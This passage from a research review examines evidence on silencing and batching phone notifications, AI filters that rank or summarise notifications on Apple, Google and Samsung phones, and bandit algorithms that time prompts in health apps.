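The trial also lasted only two weeks. It found no effect on depression and didn't measure burnout, so at most it supports a claim that days were less stressful.

### Turning notifications off

In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Dekker and colleagues tested the common advice to turn notifications off. They ran a randomised trial with 205 participants and preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. People in the treatment group disabled their notifications for a week. Software logged how they used their phones, and they answered daily questions about their experience.

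Participants who turned notifications off checked their phones as often as before and spent as long on them. They didn't feel more productive, less distracted by their phones or more in control of them. They did report a weaker checking habit, which Dekker and colleagues interpret as more intentional use. But their fear of missing out rose, and the team concluded that turning notifications off brings more drawbacks than improvements.

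If the trial's 205 participants were split evenly between two groups, it would usually have detected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but often missed one of 0.2. Its finding of no effect is therefore evidence against large benefits, but small ones remain possible.

An earlier experiment found both benefits and harms. For *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016), 30 people, mostly office workers, students and university staff, turned off alerts on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with a normal one. The researchers had planned to run each condition for a week but shortened it to a day because so many people refused to go a week without notifications.

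On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I felt distracted" was 2.6 with notifications and 1.9 without them, and agreement with "I felt productive" was 3.4 with them and 3.9 without. Turning notifications off raised worry about missing them from 1.8 to 2.9 and lowered feeling connected with one's social group from 3.9 to 3.1. Average stress was 2.0 on both days. Pielot and Rello suggest that less distraction and more worry may have cancelled out each other's effect on stress.

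The interviews suggest that people reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. One person felt "liberated", while another left the phone's screen on all day to avoid missing a friend's message. Twelve of the 30 said they had checked for notifications more often than usual, yet people also tended to agree more that they had forgotten to check for long periods. Neither change is certain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass because they look for a change in only one direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the rise in checking would narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

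Some participants still found the day useful. In the published version, Pielot and Rello (2017) report that about two-thirds intended to change how they managed notifications, and that half were still following through two years later. Many planned to keep alerts only from messaging apps, or to silence the phone only while working, which are more selective approaches than any of these trials tested.

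Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in *Silence Your Phones*, ran a longer experiment with 221 students at the University of British Columbia. Each student spent one week with alerts on and the phone within reach or sight, and another with alerts off and the phone out of sight. On a scale from 1 to 4, inattention averaged 2.38 with alerts on and 2.27 with them off. Hyperactivity, which includes restlessness and fidgeting, averaged 2.11 with alerts on and 2.01 with them off. They found no direct effect on productivity or wellbeing.

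The published effect sizes, 0.44 and 0.45, aren't comparable to those for batching, although they look similar. They match a formula meant for two separate groups, but these students took part in both conditions. Dividing each difference by the ordinary spread of scores, as in the batching trial, gives about 0.19 for inattention and 0.18 for hyperactivity. Dekker's trial could easily have missed effects this small.

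The experiment also can't show that notifications alone caused these differences. A phone at the bottom of a bag is harder to pick up on a whim, so hiding it may have reduced the students' own checking as well as the interruptions. Kushlev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that the students knew about both conditions and may have reported what they expected to feel.

### Checking email three times a day

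People can also create batches themselves by deciding when to look. In Kushlev and Dunn's experiment, 124 adults were asked to check email as often as they could for one week and three times a day for another, with the inbox closed and alerts off between checks. They reported checking about five times a day in the limited week, compared with 13 in the unlimited week and 15 before the experiment.

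They received about the same volume of email in both weeks, so the main difference was how often they checked it. On a scale from 0 to 4, daily stress was 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the other. The published effect size is 0.37, but the formula inflates this too, and the ordinary calculation gives about 0.16. When people looked back on each week as a whole, they rated the two as equally stressful, and they felt no more productive in the limited week.

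Kushlev and Dunn recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom over when to check it. About two-thirds were students. The students felt less distracted by email during the week they limited their checking, but the other participants, who worked in fields such as health care and finance, did not. Kushlev and Dunn acknowledge that a person whose job depends on constant updates might find three checks a day more stressful than thirty.

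### Removing the internet as well

A much harsher intervention had broader benefits. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call and text, and they could go online with other devices. One group started immediately, while a waiting-list group carried on as normal for two weeks before starting the block.

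In the group that went first, daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161. Across both groups, mental health (effect size 0.56), wellbeing (0.45) and accuracy on a computer test of sustained attention (0.23) improved after the block. These effect sizes divide the average change by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the batching results. Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of people improved on at least one of the three outcomes, which is only slightly more than the 87.5% expected by chance if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

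Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block active for at least 10 of the 14 days, but the main analysis didn't exclude anyone for failing to comply.

The block removed videos, social media and games as well as notifications, and the people who used it spent more time outdoors, with other people and exercising. The researchers found that these changes statistically accounted for part of the improvement. Silencing notifications doesn't free up time for these activities if people keep using their phones as much as before, as Dekker's logs showed they did. The trial therefore supports spending less time online on a phone, but offers little evidence about when a phone should deliver alerts.

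### Fear of missing out

Fear of missing out is the most consistent side effect in these experiments. In one trial, it rose both among people who received notifications in three batches a day and among those who received none. It also rose in Dekker's trial when notifications were disabled. Pielot and Rello's participants reported a similar worry after a single day.

Some of this fear was justified. Eight of Pielot and Rello's 30 participants said they had missed something important or urgent, including a group's plan to meet and sign a birthday card. Friends got angry about slow replies. In Fitz's trial, a survey that opened after 7 p.m. asked people to rate the statement "I felt I was missing out on important notifications". Someone whose phone had held all notifications since 3 p.m. could have been right to agree. The last batch came at 9 p.m., so the survey's timing may have exaggerated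 the effect.

Worry about missing messages doesn't necessarily make people more anxious in general. People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more strongly that they were missing notifications, but their anxiety didn't clearly increase. Those who got no notifications also had this feeling more strongly, and their anxiety rose too. Fitz and colleagues found that the extra anxiety was correlated with a broader fear of missing out by not checking the phone, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

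*The Simple Phone Habit That Can Quietly Make You More Anxious*, a press article by Fike (2026), reports that muting notifications can lead some people to check their phones more often. Pielot and Rello's interviews support this, but the logs from larger trials don't show a general increase. Checking didn't change in Dekker's trial. In Fitz's, people without notifications unlocked their phones 46 times a day, compared with 57 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

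### Why the results differ

Fitz's and Dekker's trials mostly agree when the treatments match, though they seem to contradict each other overall. Dekker and colleagues disabled notifications, so their trial is best compared with Fitz's no-notification group. That group, too, felt no more productive or in control, and had more fear of missing out. It reported checking the phone for specific reasons more often than the control group did, which fits the weaker checking habit in Dekker's trial. The results for Fitz's group that received three batches a day were different.

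One explanation is that people who expect a batch at three o'clock can leave the phone alone until then, while people who get no notifications can find out what has arrived only by checking. The drop in unlocks with three batches fits this explanation. The rise in the feeling of missing notifications fits it less well, because people who trusted the schedule should have worried less. It also doesn't explain why hourly batches, which involve a much shorter wait, had so little effect, though perhaps 16 interruptions a day are still too many.

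Fitz and colleagues put more weight on user control. The students in *Silence Your Phones* changed their own settings and could turn the sound back on when they needed to, and their attention improved slightly. In Fitz's trial, the people who got no notifications couldn't override the app, and their attention didn't improve. But the people who got three batches a day couldn't override it either, and they felt more in control of their phones than the control group did. A lack of control may make having no notifications harder to bear, but it can't be the whole explanation. The students had also put their phones out of sight, which may have helped.

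The results also depend on which questions participants are asked. In Fitz's trial, three batches improved scores on the inattention questionnaire but did not change people's ratings of how distracted they had felt that day. Limiting email lowered stress in daily ratings but not in the weekly one. Dekker and colleagues asked specifically about distraction by the phone, rather than general inattention.

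The samples also differ, from Canadian students to Indian technology workers, as do the demands other people make on them. An employee who silences a phone while colleagues still expect answers within minutes may be interrupted less but lose some of their goodwill. Fitz and colleagues, like Kushlev and Dunn, suggest trying such changes with whole teams, so that expectations change along with the settings.

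Kostadin Kushlev is also an author of four of these six studies, including the batching trial, so their results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Dekker is more pessimistic in *(Dis)engagement by design* (2026), a doctoral thesis that combines a study of the general population with three sets of field experiments. Dekker concludes that built-in tools such as notification settings, app limits and screen-time trackers are often ineffective, and that when they do work, people tend to enjoy their phones less. Dekker favours changing the design of platforms over leaving users to manage on their own.

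Of these rules, three batches a day is the hardest for adaptive timing to beat. Neither the Yahoo! JAPAN trial nor the Attelia experiments compared delivery at breakpoints with delivery on a fixed schedule. A fair test would give one group three batches at fixed hours and another group three batches at the detected breakpoints nearest those hours. Both groups would be interrupted equally often, so any difference in stress or attention would come from the timing. Letting both groups open a batch early would also show whether people still feel the need to check when they know they can.

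## Filtering by importance and the cost of missed messages

A schedule of three batches a day delays a message from a child's school for as long as it delays a shop's discount offer. Apple, Google and Samsung now build software into their phones that uses AI models to estimate how important a notification is. The phone then moves the important ones up the list or silences the rest. It can also condense several notifications into a line or two.

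Errors do more harm in some of these features than in others. A message that the phone ranks too low can still make a sound, but the user may not see a silenced one for hours. A bad summary can mislead the reader about what a message says.

### What Apple, Google and Samsung offer

Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes all three functions. Priority Notifications puts the notifications that seem most important at the top of the stack. Reduce Interruptions, a Focus (a mode that limits which notifications get through), silences those that seem less important. Apple gives a text about an early pickup from daycare as an example of one that should get through. Summaries condense long or stacked notifications from apps the user chooses.

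Reduce Interruptions uses each notification's content and sender, according to MacRumors' *Apple Patenting Way to Improve Notification Summaries and 'Reduce Interruptions' Focus* (2026). Apple states that a model on the phone selects Priority Notifications, so the text doesn't have to leave the device. Apple also asks app developers to label their notifications with one of four urgency levels. For example, a restaurant recommendation should be "passive" and a warning about account security "time sensitive". For messages from people, the phone uses the sender instead.

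Users can overrule the model. If they set a Focus to allow or silence a particular person or app, that choice always applies. The same is true when they add the AI filter to another Focus, such as one for work, by turning on Intelligent Breakthrough & Silencing. They can also turn priority ranking and summaries on or off for each app. MacRumors' *iOS 18.4 Adds Apple Intelligence Priority Notifications Feature* (2025) reported that Priority Notifications was off by default when it first appeared in a test version of iOS.

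The Notification Organizer on Google's Pixel phones sorts notifications by type. It groups and silences promotions and news by default, and users can add social and suggested content, according to Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications*. A reviewer at Android Authority found that it sorts by content rather than by app, so an app's chat messages still make a sound while its promotions don't. Sorting by type is easier than judging urgency, but it could silence an alert about a nearby wildfire along with other news. Users can exclude any app from the organizer. Pixel summaries are off by default and cover only messaging apps.

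The Galaxy S26's Notification highlights feature moves important notifications to the top and summarises chats. Samsung (2026) bases importance on "user information and notification content", which the phone processes itself, and lets users switch either function off for each app. Android Central's *Your Galaxy S26 has two hidden AI notification features* describes the ranking as learning which apps someone opens first and which notifications they interact with most. If so, it has the same weakness as the Yahoo! JAPAN system, which learned from clicks. It could rank a group chat that someone opens many times a day above a rare but important message from their clinic.

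### Importance and situation

Horvitz's cost rule requires estimates of the message's importance, which mostly determines the harm from delay, and the person's situation, which determines how disruptive an interruption would be. An invitation to lunch is no trouble to someone waiting for a bus, but a nuisance to someone giving a presentation. A filter that considers only importance treats the two cases alike. Software that detects only breakpoints ignores importance, so it holds the daycare's text as long as the lunch invitation.

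Phone makers' filters are mostly of the first kind. According to MacRumors, Reduce Interruptions doesn't consider what someone is doing on the phone. Some summaries do wait for a lull. Galaxy phones wait until the screen is off and three minutes have passed since the last message in a one-to-one chat, or nine minutes in a group chat. But this delays only the summary. Microsoft's design guidelines for AI systems go further and recommend timing interruptions according to the user's current task and environment.

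Apple has at least considered combining the two kinds of judgement. In February 2026 it filed a patent application, published that August, for a device that monitors what someone is doing, compares it with a set of rules and then decides whether to interrupt. According to MacRumors, the main example is a prompt from the device itself, perhaps after someone has been scrolling for a long time. MacRumors itself suggested that Apple could use the same check to hold back other apps' notifications, for instance during a long call. The US patent office had not yet examined the application when MacRumors reported on it, and Apple may never build the system.

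A combined filter would also be affected by errors in both estimates, and Lin's results suggest that its estimate of a new user's situation would often be wrong.

### What a 95% accurate filter misses

Suppose someone gets 100 notifications a day, of which 2 are urgent, and a filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. On average, it lets through 1.9 of the urgent notifications and 4.9 (5%) of the other 98, so the person gets 6.8 notifications a day instead of 100.

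The filter also silences 0.1 urgent notifications a day, or one every ten days. And most of what gets through is still not urgent:

share of alerts that are urgent = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 4.9) = 28%

Ordinary notifications outnumber urgent ones by 49 to 1, so a filter that mistakes even a small share of them for urgent produces more false alerts than real ones. A single accuracy figure is not much use, because a filter that silenced everything would be right 98% of the time while missing every urgent message.

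These filters usually score each notification and let it through if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets through more urgent notifications but also more ordinary ones. The table shows this trade-off for the same invented filter, assuming that the scores of urgent and ordinary notifications follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Urgent notifications caught | Urgent notifications missed | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are urgent |
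|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83% | 1 every 3 days | 2.6 | 63% |
| Balanced | 95% | 1 every 10 days | 6.8 | 28% |
| Loose | 99% | 1 every 50 days | 18.4 | 11% |
| Very loose | 99.9% | 1 every 500 days | 43.2 | 5% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed urgent message is than a needless alert. If a needless alert counts as one unit of harm and a missed urgent message as 10, the strict setting does the least harm, with 4.3 units a day compared with 5.9 for the balanced setting. If a missed urgent message counts as 500, the loose setting is best, with 26 units a day compared with 55 for the balanced setting and 42 for the very loose one. A parent with a sick child and a student on holiday would want different settings, and the parent's preference would change from week to week. The companies' help pages describe switches for apps and, in Apple's case, people, but no control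 over how strict the filter is.

The 95% figure is invented because the companies' help pages for these features give no rates for urgent messages missed or ordinary ones let through. Samsung's *Troubleshoot Notification highlights on your Galaxy phone* says that ordinary notifications may get priority because of "keyword-based criteria" and promises improvements, but it doesn't mention urgent messages that the ranking misses. Elsewhere, Samsung tells customers that the feature ensures "you never miss what matters most", which a ranking could guarantee only by putting every message at the top.

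Missed messages are hard to measure. In the example, the filter silences about 93 notifications a day, and only one in 930 of those is urgent, so a researcher would have to ask people about nearly a thousand silenced notifications to find a single miss. People also disagree about what counts as urgent, as they did in Zheng's experiment. But a phone maker could run such a study with a few hundred volunteers. Without that study, customers can't know which row of the table applies to them.

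### Summaries that changed the news

The best-documented failures are in summaries. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed notifications from the BBC's app into an alert falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC's logo appeared beside the claim.

Other errors followed the same pattern. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had become "Netanyahu arrested". The shortened version dropped one word and so described an arrest that never happened. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists more cases. One summary falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, and another named the winner of the darts world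 championship before play began.

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained to Apple in December and got no response until January, when Apple promised only to make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism and another false summary of *Washington Post* headlines, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps that month. Summaries for other apps continued, now in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple also labelled the feature a test version, warned that it could make mistakes and let people turn it off from the lock screen.

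The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that would have ended it. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that human oversight is the only systematic way companies have to rule out invented content. Willison also argued that headline summaries need human review. But no editor can review these summaries, because each phone generates its own from whatever mix of notifications its owner has received.

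News summaries returned in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, people had to choose to turn on summaries for news and could report bad ones. Apple warned them in red text that summaries might change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported odd summaries again. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that Apple still kept the feature in the finished iOS 26.

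The warning is honest, but readers who follow it have to open the original notifications, which the summary was supposed to spare them from doing.

Google took a more cautious approach to notification summaries. While the feature was still in development, Android Authority's *Android's upcoming notification summaries could avoid the pitfalls of Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that it would cover only conversations, to improve accuracy. This avoids false headlines, but summaries of conversations aren't necessarily more accurate. Newsrooms notice when a summary misquotes them and can complain publicly. If a summary turns "I can't make it unless the train's on time" into "Can't make it", two friends can miss each other without anyone recording an error. Mistakenly silenced messages also go unrecorded, so the public record of failures probably reflects who is able to complain more than where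 these systems fail most.

### Who gets more of the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between people, and language is the clearest case. Samsung's software can prioritise a notification only if it is in the phone's system language. Suppose someone's phone is set to English, but their mother writes in Polish. If a quarter of their urgent messages are in Polish and the rest are in English, a ranking that catches 95% of the urgent English messages catches only 71% of all urgent messages. The mother's messages still arrive, but they are never prioritised.

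Google's Notification Organizer works only if the phone's main language is English and its region is one of six countries, including Japan and Germany. A Pixel owner who uses the phone in Spanish gets no help with promotions, but also runs no risk of the organizer silencing something urgent.

Filters may also work less well for some relationships than others. "Call me" is urgent from a sister whose father is in hospital and ordinary from a colleague, but a filter that uses only the text would rate both the same. A model that also uses the sender can do better, but mostly for people who write often. It has little data on a neighbour who writes for the first time in a year because water is coming through the ceiling.

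Summaries can also treat people unequally. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the model that runs on Apple's devices. Across summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian, according to The Decoder. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of its size invented associations in 6% of cases, so small models don't have to make this many errors.

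These rates don't directly apply to everyday use because, as AppleInsider points out, the researchers used developer tools and wrote deliberately ambiguous texts. They also tested summaries, so their results don't show whether Apple's ranking gives some people's messages lower priority.

### Too much trust and too little

In the worked example, someone who checks the silenced notifications every evening will find nothing urgent on nine days out of ten. Most people would soon stop looking. A better filter gives people less reason to check it, so a missed message is likely to wait longer. The presentation may also encourage people to trust the filter. In its analysis of the news summaries, the BBC observed that displaying AI-written text prominently implies that it is reliable.

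People without a filter also miss urgent messages among 100 notifications, particularly if they have learned to ignore the sound, as happens with clinical alerts. If a filter raises the share of alerts that are urgent from 2% to 28%, each alert is more worth checking. A filter that misses one urgent message every ten days could still be an improvement for someone who used to miss one a week. Testing this would take a trial that counted missed urgent messages with and without the filter.

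People who don't trust the filter may check the silenced notifications too often. Fear of missing out rose in the trials of batching and silencing, and a filter gives people a similar reason to wonder what they are missing. If the person in the example checks the silenced notifications ten times a day, those checks plus the 6.8 alerts make about 17 interruptions. That is about as many as hourly batches produce, and hourly batches had little benefit in Fitz's trial.

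### Allow-lists, visible messages and explanations

An allow-list is a list of people or apps whose notifications always get through. Apple lets users build one for any Focus. On Android, users can mark conversations as a priority. Google says these conversations appear at the top and get through even when Do Not Disturb is on.

An allow-list can leave more missed messages than a looser threshold that produces the same number of alerts. Suppose five close contacts send one of the day's two urgent messages, along with ten ordinary ones. Putting them on the list halves the misses to one every 20 days, but raises the number of alerts from 6.8 to about 16 a day. Lowering the threshold until it produced 16 alerts would cut misses to about one every 40 days. A list is still useful because its owner knows what it does. A text from the daycare's number will get through whatever its wording or language,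 so there is less need to check. A list can't help with the neighbour's message about the leaking ceiling, because people don't think to add someone who never writes.

If silenced notifications stay visible, people see important messages late instead of missing them. iDownloadBlog's *How to use the Reduce Interruptions Focus on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* explains that iPhones keep them in Notification Center. Pixel phones collect them in groups, and 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Notification Organizer to Pixel* mentions an option to keep the groups expanded. If someone checks every two hours, a silenced urgent message waits an hour on average. That delay is fine for a change of dinner plans, but not for a message that a child is waiting to be picked up from daycare.

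People could correct the filter more easily if the phone showed why it held a message. A silenced message might carry a note such as "held because it looks like a promotion", with a button to allow similar messages. The owner could then see whether the model had misclassified the text or had no data on the sender, and could better judge how often to check for held messages. Apple, Google and Samsung explain in their help pages how to turn filtering off for an app, but not how to find out why the phone held or promoted a particular message.

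## Learning when to prompt people in health apps

A health app can send a reminder to go for a walk at any hour or not at all, because the reminder has no deadline and doesn't come from another person. The only reason to send it is that it might help. When a child's school sends a text, a phone can only deliver it sooner or later, and the text often has a deadline.

Researchers call apps that try to prompt people at helpful moments "just-in-time adaptive interventions." *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that make a series of decisions during everyday life to support someone's health. The best-studied example is HeartSteps, which suggests short walks. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes two others, Oralytics for tooth brushing and MiWaves for cannabis use, which decide twice a day whether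 to send a prompt.

*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* separates two conditions that a good moment for a prompt has to meet. The person must be in a state where help could make a difference, and they must be willing and able to take it. Someone driving home after a day at a desk meets the first condition but not the second. Breakpoint detection deals only with whether the person is willing and able to take help.

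These apps also differ from Yahoo! JAPAN's system in their reward, which is supposed to be the user's own goal rather than clicks but in practice is a stand-in for that goal. People use HeartSteps to become healthier over months or years, but its algorithm counts steps in the next 30 minutes. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* calls the long-term goal the distal outcome and the short-term one the proximal outcome. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) points out that learning methods commonly optimise the proximal outcome. If a prompt at noon gets someone to take the walk they would have taken at one o'clock, the algorithm records a success, although the person has walked no further that day.

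### Randomising every prompt

Before an app can learn when prompts work, researchers have to find out whether they work at all. They can test this with a micro-randomised trial, which randomly decides whether to send a prompt each time the app could send one, rather than randomising each person once to get the app or not, as an ordinary trial does.

In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks and chose five times of day when it could contact them. At each of those times, the app randomly sent nothing (40% probability), a suggestion to walk (30%), or a suggestion to break up a spell of sitting (30%). That gave up to 210 random draws per person. The researchers could then compare the half-hours after a suggestion with the half-hours after the app sent nothing, for the same people. Because the choice was random, bad weather and busy days should have affected both about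 equally.

The same data can show, for example, whether suggestions work better at home or at work, or in the first week or the last. But everyone in such a trial gets prompts, so it can't show whether people with the app walk more than people without it.

On average, a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half-hour. This 14% increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

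The effect behind these averages declined steeply. At the start of the study, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual count. Later suggestions must have added far fewer for the average to be 59. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports the same pattern among 93 students over six weeks. Sending any message initially added 729 steps a day, but the effect then shrank.

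The decline has at least two possible causes. People may tire of prompts because they get too many, in which case sending fewer would help. Or the novelty of the study may wear off regardless of how many prompts they get, in which case no schedule would help much. The HeartSteps data give some support to the first explanation, because suggestions seemed to work less well when people had recently received several others.

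For some people, the exact timing of a message may not matter. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, sent suggestions to walk to 49 adults aged 40 or over and found no detectable rise in steps over the next four hours. In interviews, participants said they took the messages as reminders for the whole day, so an hour's difference in delivery would matter little to them.

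### How a contextual bandit learns

The second HeartSteps trial, a 90-day study of people with mildly raised blood pressure, used an algorithm that learned separately for each participant. The algorithm was based on a contextual bandit, a name that comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to play the machines to find out which pays best, and loses money on the poor ones while doing so. "Contextual" means that the best choice depends on the situation.

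Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe a cycle that runs five times a day, with an update every night:

1. **Observe.** The app notes the person's location, the temperature, their steps in the past half-hour and the day before, how much their activity at that hour has varied over the past week, and how many suggestions they have had lately. If they seem to be driving, it sends nothing.
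2. **Choose.** The algorithm has an estimate of how much a suggestion would increase walking in this situation, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It works out the probability that a suggestion is worth sending, and sends one with that probability.
3. **Record.** The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.
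4. **Update.** Each night, the algorithm revises its estimates using everything it has recorded about that person.

The method in the second step is called Thompson sampling. If the algorithm estimates that a suggestion adds 20% to someone's steps, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, the chance that the true effect is above zero is about 84%. If more data lower the estimate to 5%, with a standard error of 10 points, the chance falls to about 69%, and the app sends fewer suggestions.

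HeartSteps also keeps the probability of sending a prompt between 10% and 80%, so the app sometimes prompts people when there is little reason to and sometimes sends nothing when a prompt would probably help. This randomness lets the algorithm detect changes in someone's habits and gives researchers prompted and unprompted moments to compare after the trial.

The algorithm gets only five noisy observations per person per day. Learning from scratch would take too long, so Liao and colleagues used data from the first trial to set the initial estimates.

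### A penalty for burden

An ordinary contextual bandit considers only the reward from the current decision. If one more suggestion would add four steps, sending it looks better than sending nothing, even if it is the twentieth that week and the person is about to stop reading them. A burden penalty corrects this by counting what the prompt costs later:

value of a prompt = extra steps now − later steps lost because of the prompt

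HeartSteps measures burden with a running total called dosage. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent any suggestion since the last decision. The dosage halves in just under three days if the app sends nothing, and climbs towards 20 if it sends a suggestion every time.

Each night, the algorithm estimates how much a higher dosage would reduce future rewards. A suggestion is worth sending only if its immediate gain exceeds this loss. This has the same effect on the decision as subtracting the loss from the recorded steps, but leaves the record unchanged.

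A hypothetical example shows how this prevents over-prompting. Suppose a suggestion adds 100 steps for someone who hasn't received one recently, and each unit of dosage reduces that gain by 6 steps. The table shows what happens once the dosage has settled.

| Suggestions a day | Average dosage | Steps gained now, per suggestion | Steps lost later, per suggestion | Total extra steps a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
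| 1 | 4 | 76 | 24 | 76 |
| 2 | 8 | 52 | 48 | 104 |
| 3 | 12 | 28 | 72 | 84 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 16 |

A bandit that optimizes only for the next half-hour would send up to four suggestions a day, because even at that rate each one adds 4 steps. The person would get twice as many interruptions as at the best setting and less than a sixth of the benefit. With the penalty, the algorithm would settle at about two a day, because at three a day each suggestion gains 28 steps but loses 72.

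Liao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 37 simulated people built from the first trial's data, and it earned more reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of them. This is weak evidence that the penalty itself works, because the simulation and the penalty rely on the same assumption about how people tire of prompts, and the algorithm also had other improvements.

In an early pilot with eight participants and no comparison group, people took 125 more steps on average in the half-hours after decision times than they had in the week before they got the app. The penalty also acted too slowly. One participant began responding less around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't cut back much until 16 July. For another, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%, so the app was sending one or two suggestions a day that probably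 did nothing. Liao and colleagues concluded that this was likely too many and began revising the algorithm.

A faster penalty would still miss some of the burden. HeartSteps counts burden only when it reduces walking, so a prompt that annoys someone in a meeting is not penalized if they walk as much as before. In the simulations, the algorithm also did best when it looked only about two days ahead, which is too short to account for fatigue that builds over a month. Gazi and colleagues warn that badly delivered prompts can lead people to remove an app altogether, which would also leave the algorithm unable to learn from the mistake.

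### Responding to prompts

People may respond to a prompt without changing their behaviour, or change their behaviour without feeling better. The evidence for each of these three outcomes is different, but claims about the apps often treat them as one.

The most direct comparison of learned and fixed timing, *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* (Morrison, Hargood and colleagues, 2017), measured only responses. It tested Healthy Mind, an Android app with breathing exercises and other tools for managing stress, which British employers offered to their staff in 2014 and 2015. It randomised users to three versions of the app. The "intelligent" version used location, movement and time of day to predict when each person would respond, and sent up to three notifications a day. The second sent one a day at a random time in the early evening, and the third sent one every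 three days during the same hours. A technical fault affected the first 85 people, which left 77 for the analysis.

Over two weeks, people viewed an average of 2.9 notifications in the intelligent group, 2.6 in the daily group and 1.3 in the occasional group. Compared with the occasional group, the effect sizes were 0.47 for the intelligent group and 0.44 for the daily group, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference. The intelligent and daily groups probably viewed more notifications because they received more, since people in all three groups viewed about 30% of those they received.

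Learned timing made no meaningful difference compared with one notification a day, but with only 25 and 19 people in those groups, the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect. The intelligent version also had little data to learn from, since it began predicting after about two notifications and sent an average of only eight in the two weeks. In interviews, most people said they picked up notifications when it suited them, regardless of when they arrived.

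Within two weeks, 15 of the 25 people in the intelligent group had stopped using the app, compared with 8 of 19 in the daily group and 13 of 33 in the occasional group. The difference could be due to chance, and stopping isn't always a failure. One person had learned the techniques and now used them without opening the app, but a system rewarded for opens would still have tried to bring that person back.

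### Changing behaviour

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial to compare learned prompts with both fixed and random ones. The team ran it at Google, which makes Fitbit activity trackers. They randomised 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days and analysed the 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., on one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise.

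The random group got messages with a random theme and time. In the fixed group, the app chose messages based on an initial survey about what kept people from exercising and when they preferred to get messages. In the learned group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time. It picked the combination that looked best 70% or 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual count.

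The table shows how many more steps a day the learned group gained than each of the other groups. Asterisks again mark differences that were significant before any correction.

| Learned messages compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296* | +210* |
| Random messages | +218* | +147 |
| Fixed messages | +238* | +135 |

Lee and colleagues had chosen the second month as their main test, and by then the advantage over random and fixed messages was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that the effects may not last. The first-month result is still the best evidence that learning can work better than a fixed rule, but the gain is small, since 218 steps take about two minutes at an ordinary walking pace. Lee and colleagues argue that this could still matter across a large population.

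Neither random nor fixed messages did detectably better than no messages. Asking people what they needed and when they wanted it didn't help, perhaps because the survey recorded their situation only once. Messages about physical surroundings, for instance, often made sense only if people had pavements or stairs nearby.

PEARL provides little evidence about the effect of timing alone, because the algorithm chose each message's theme and time together. Compared with the random group, the learned group got more messages about people's ability to exercise and more messages later in the day, and either difference could explain the extra steps. The app also chose each day's message by 5 a.m., so it couldn't react to what someone was doing later that day. It always sent one message a day, so it never learned when to send nothing.

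*NudgeRank* (2024) reports a larger gain in a bigger group. Over 12 weeks, 84,764 users of a health app who received personalised daily messages took 6.17% more steps than users who received none. This supports sending such messages, but no group received untailored ones, so the study can't show that personalisation helped. People who opened more of the messages were also more active, which might only mean that active people find messages about exercise more interesting.

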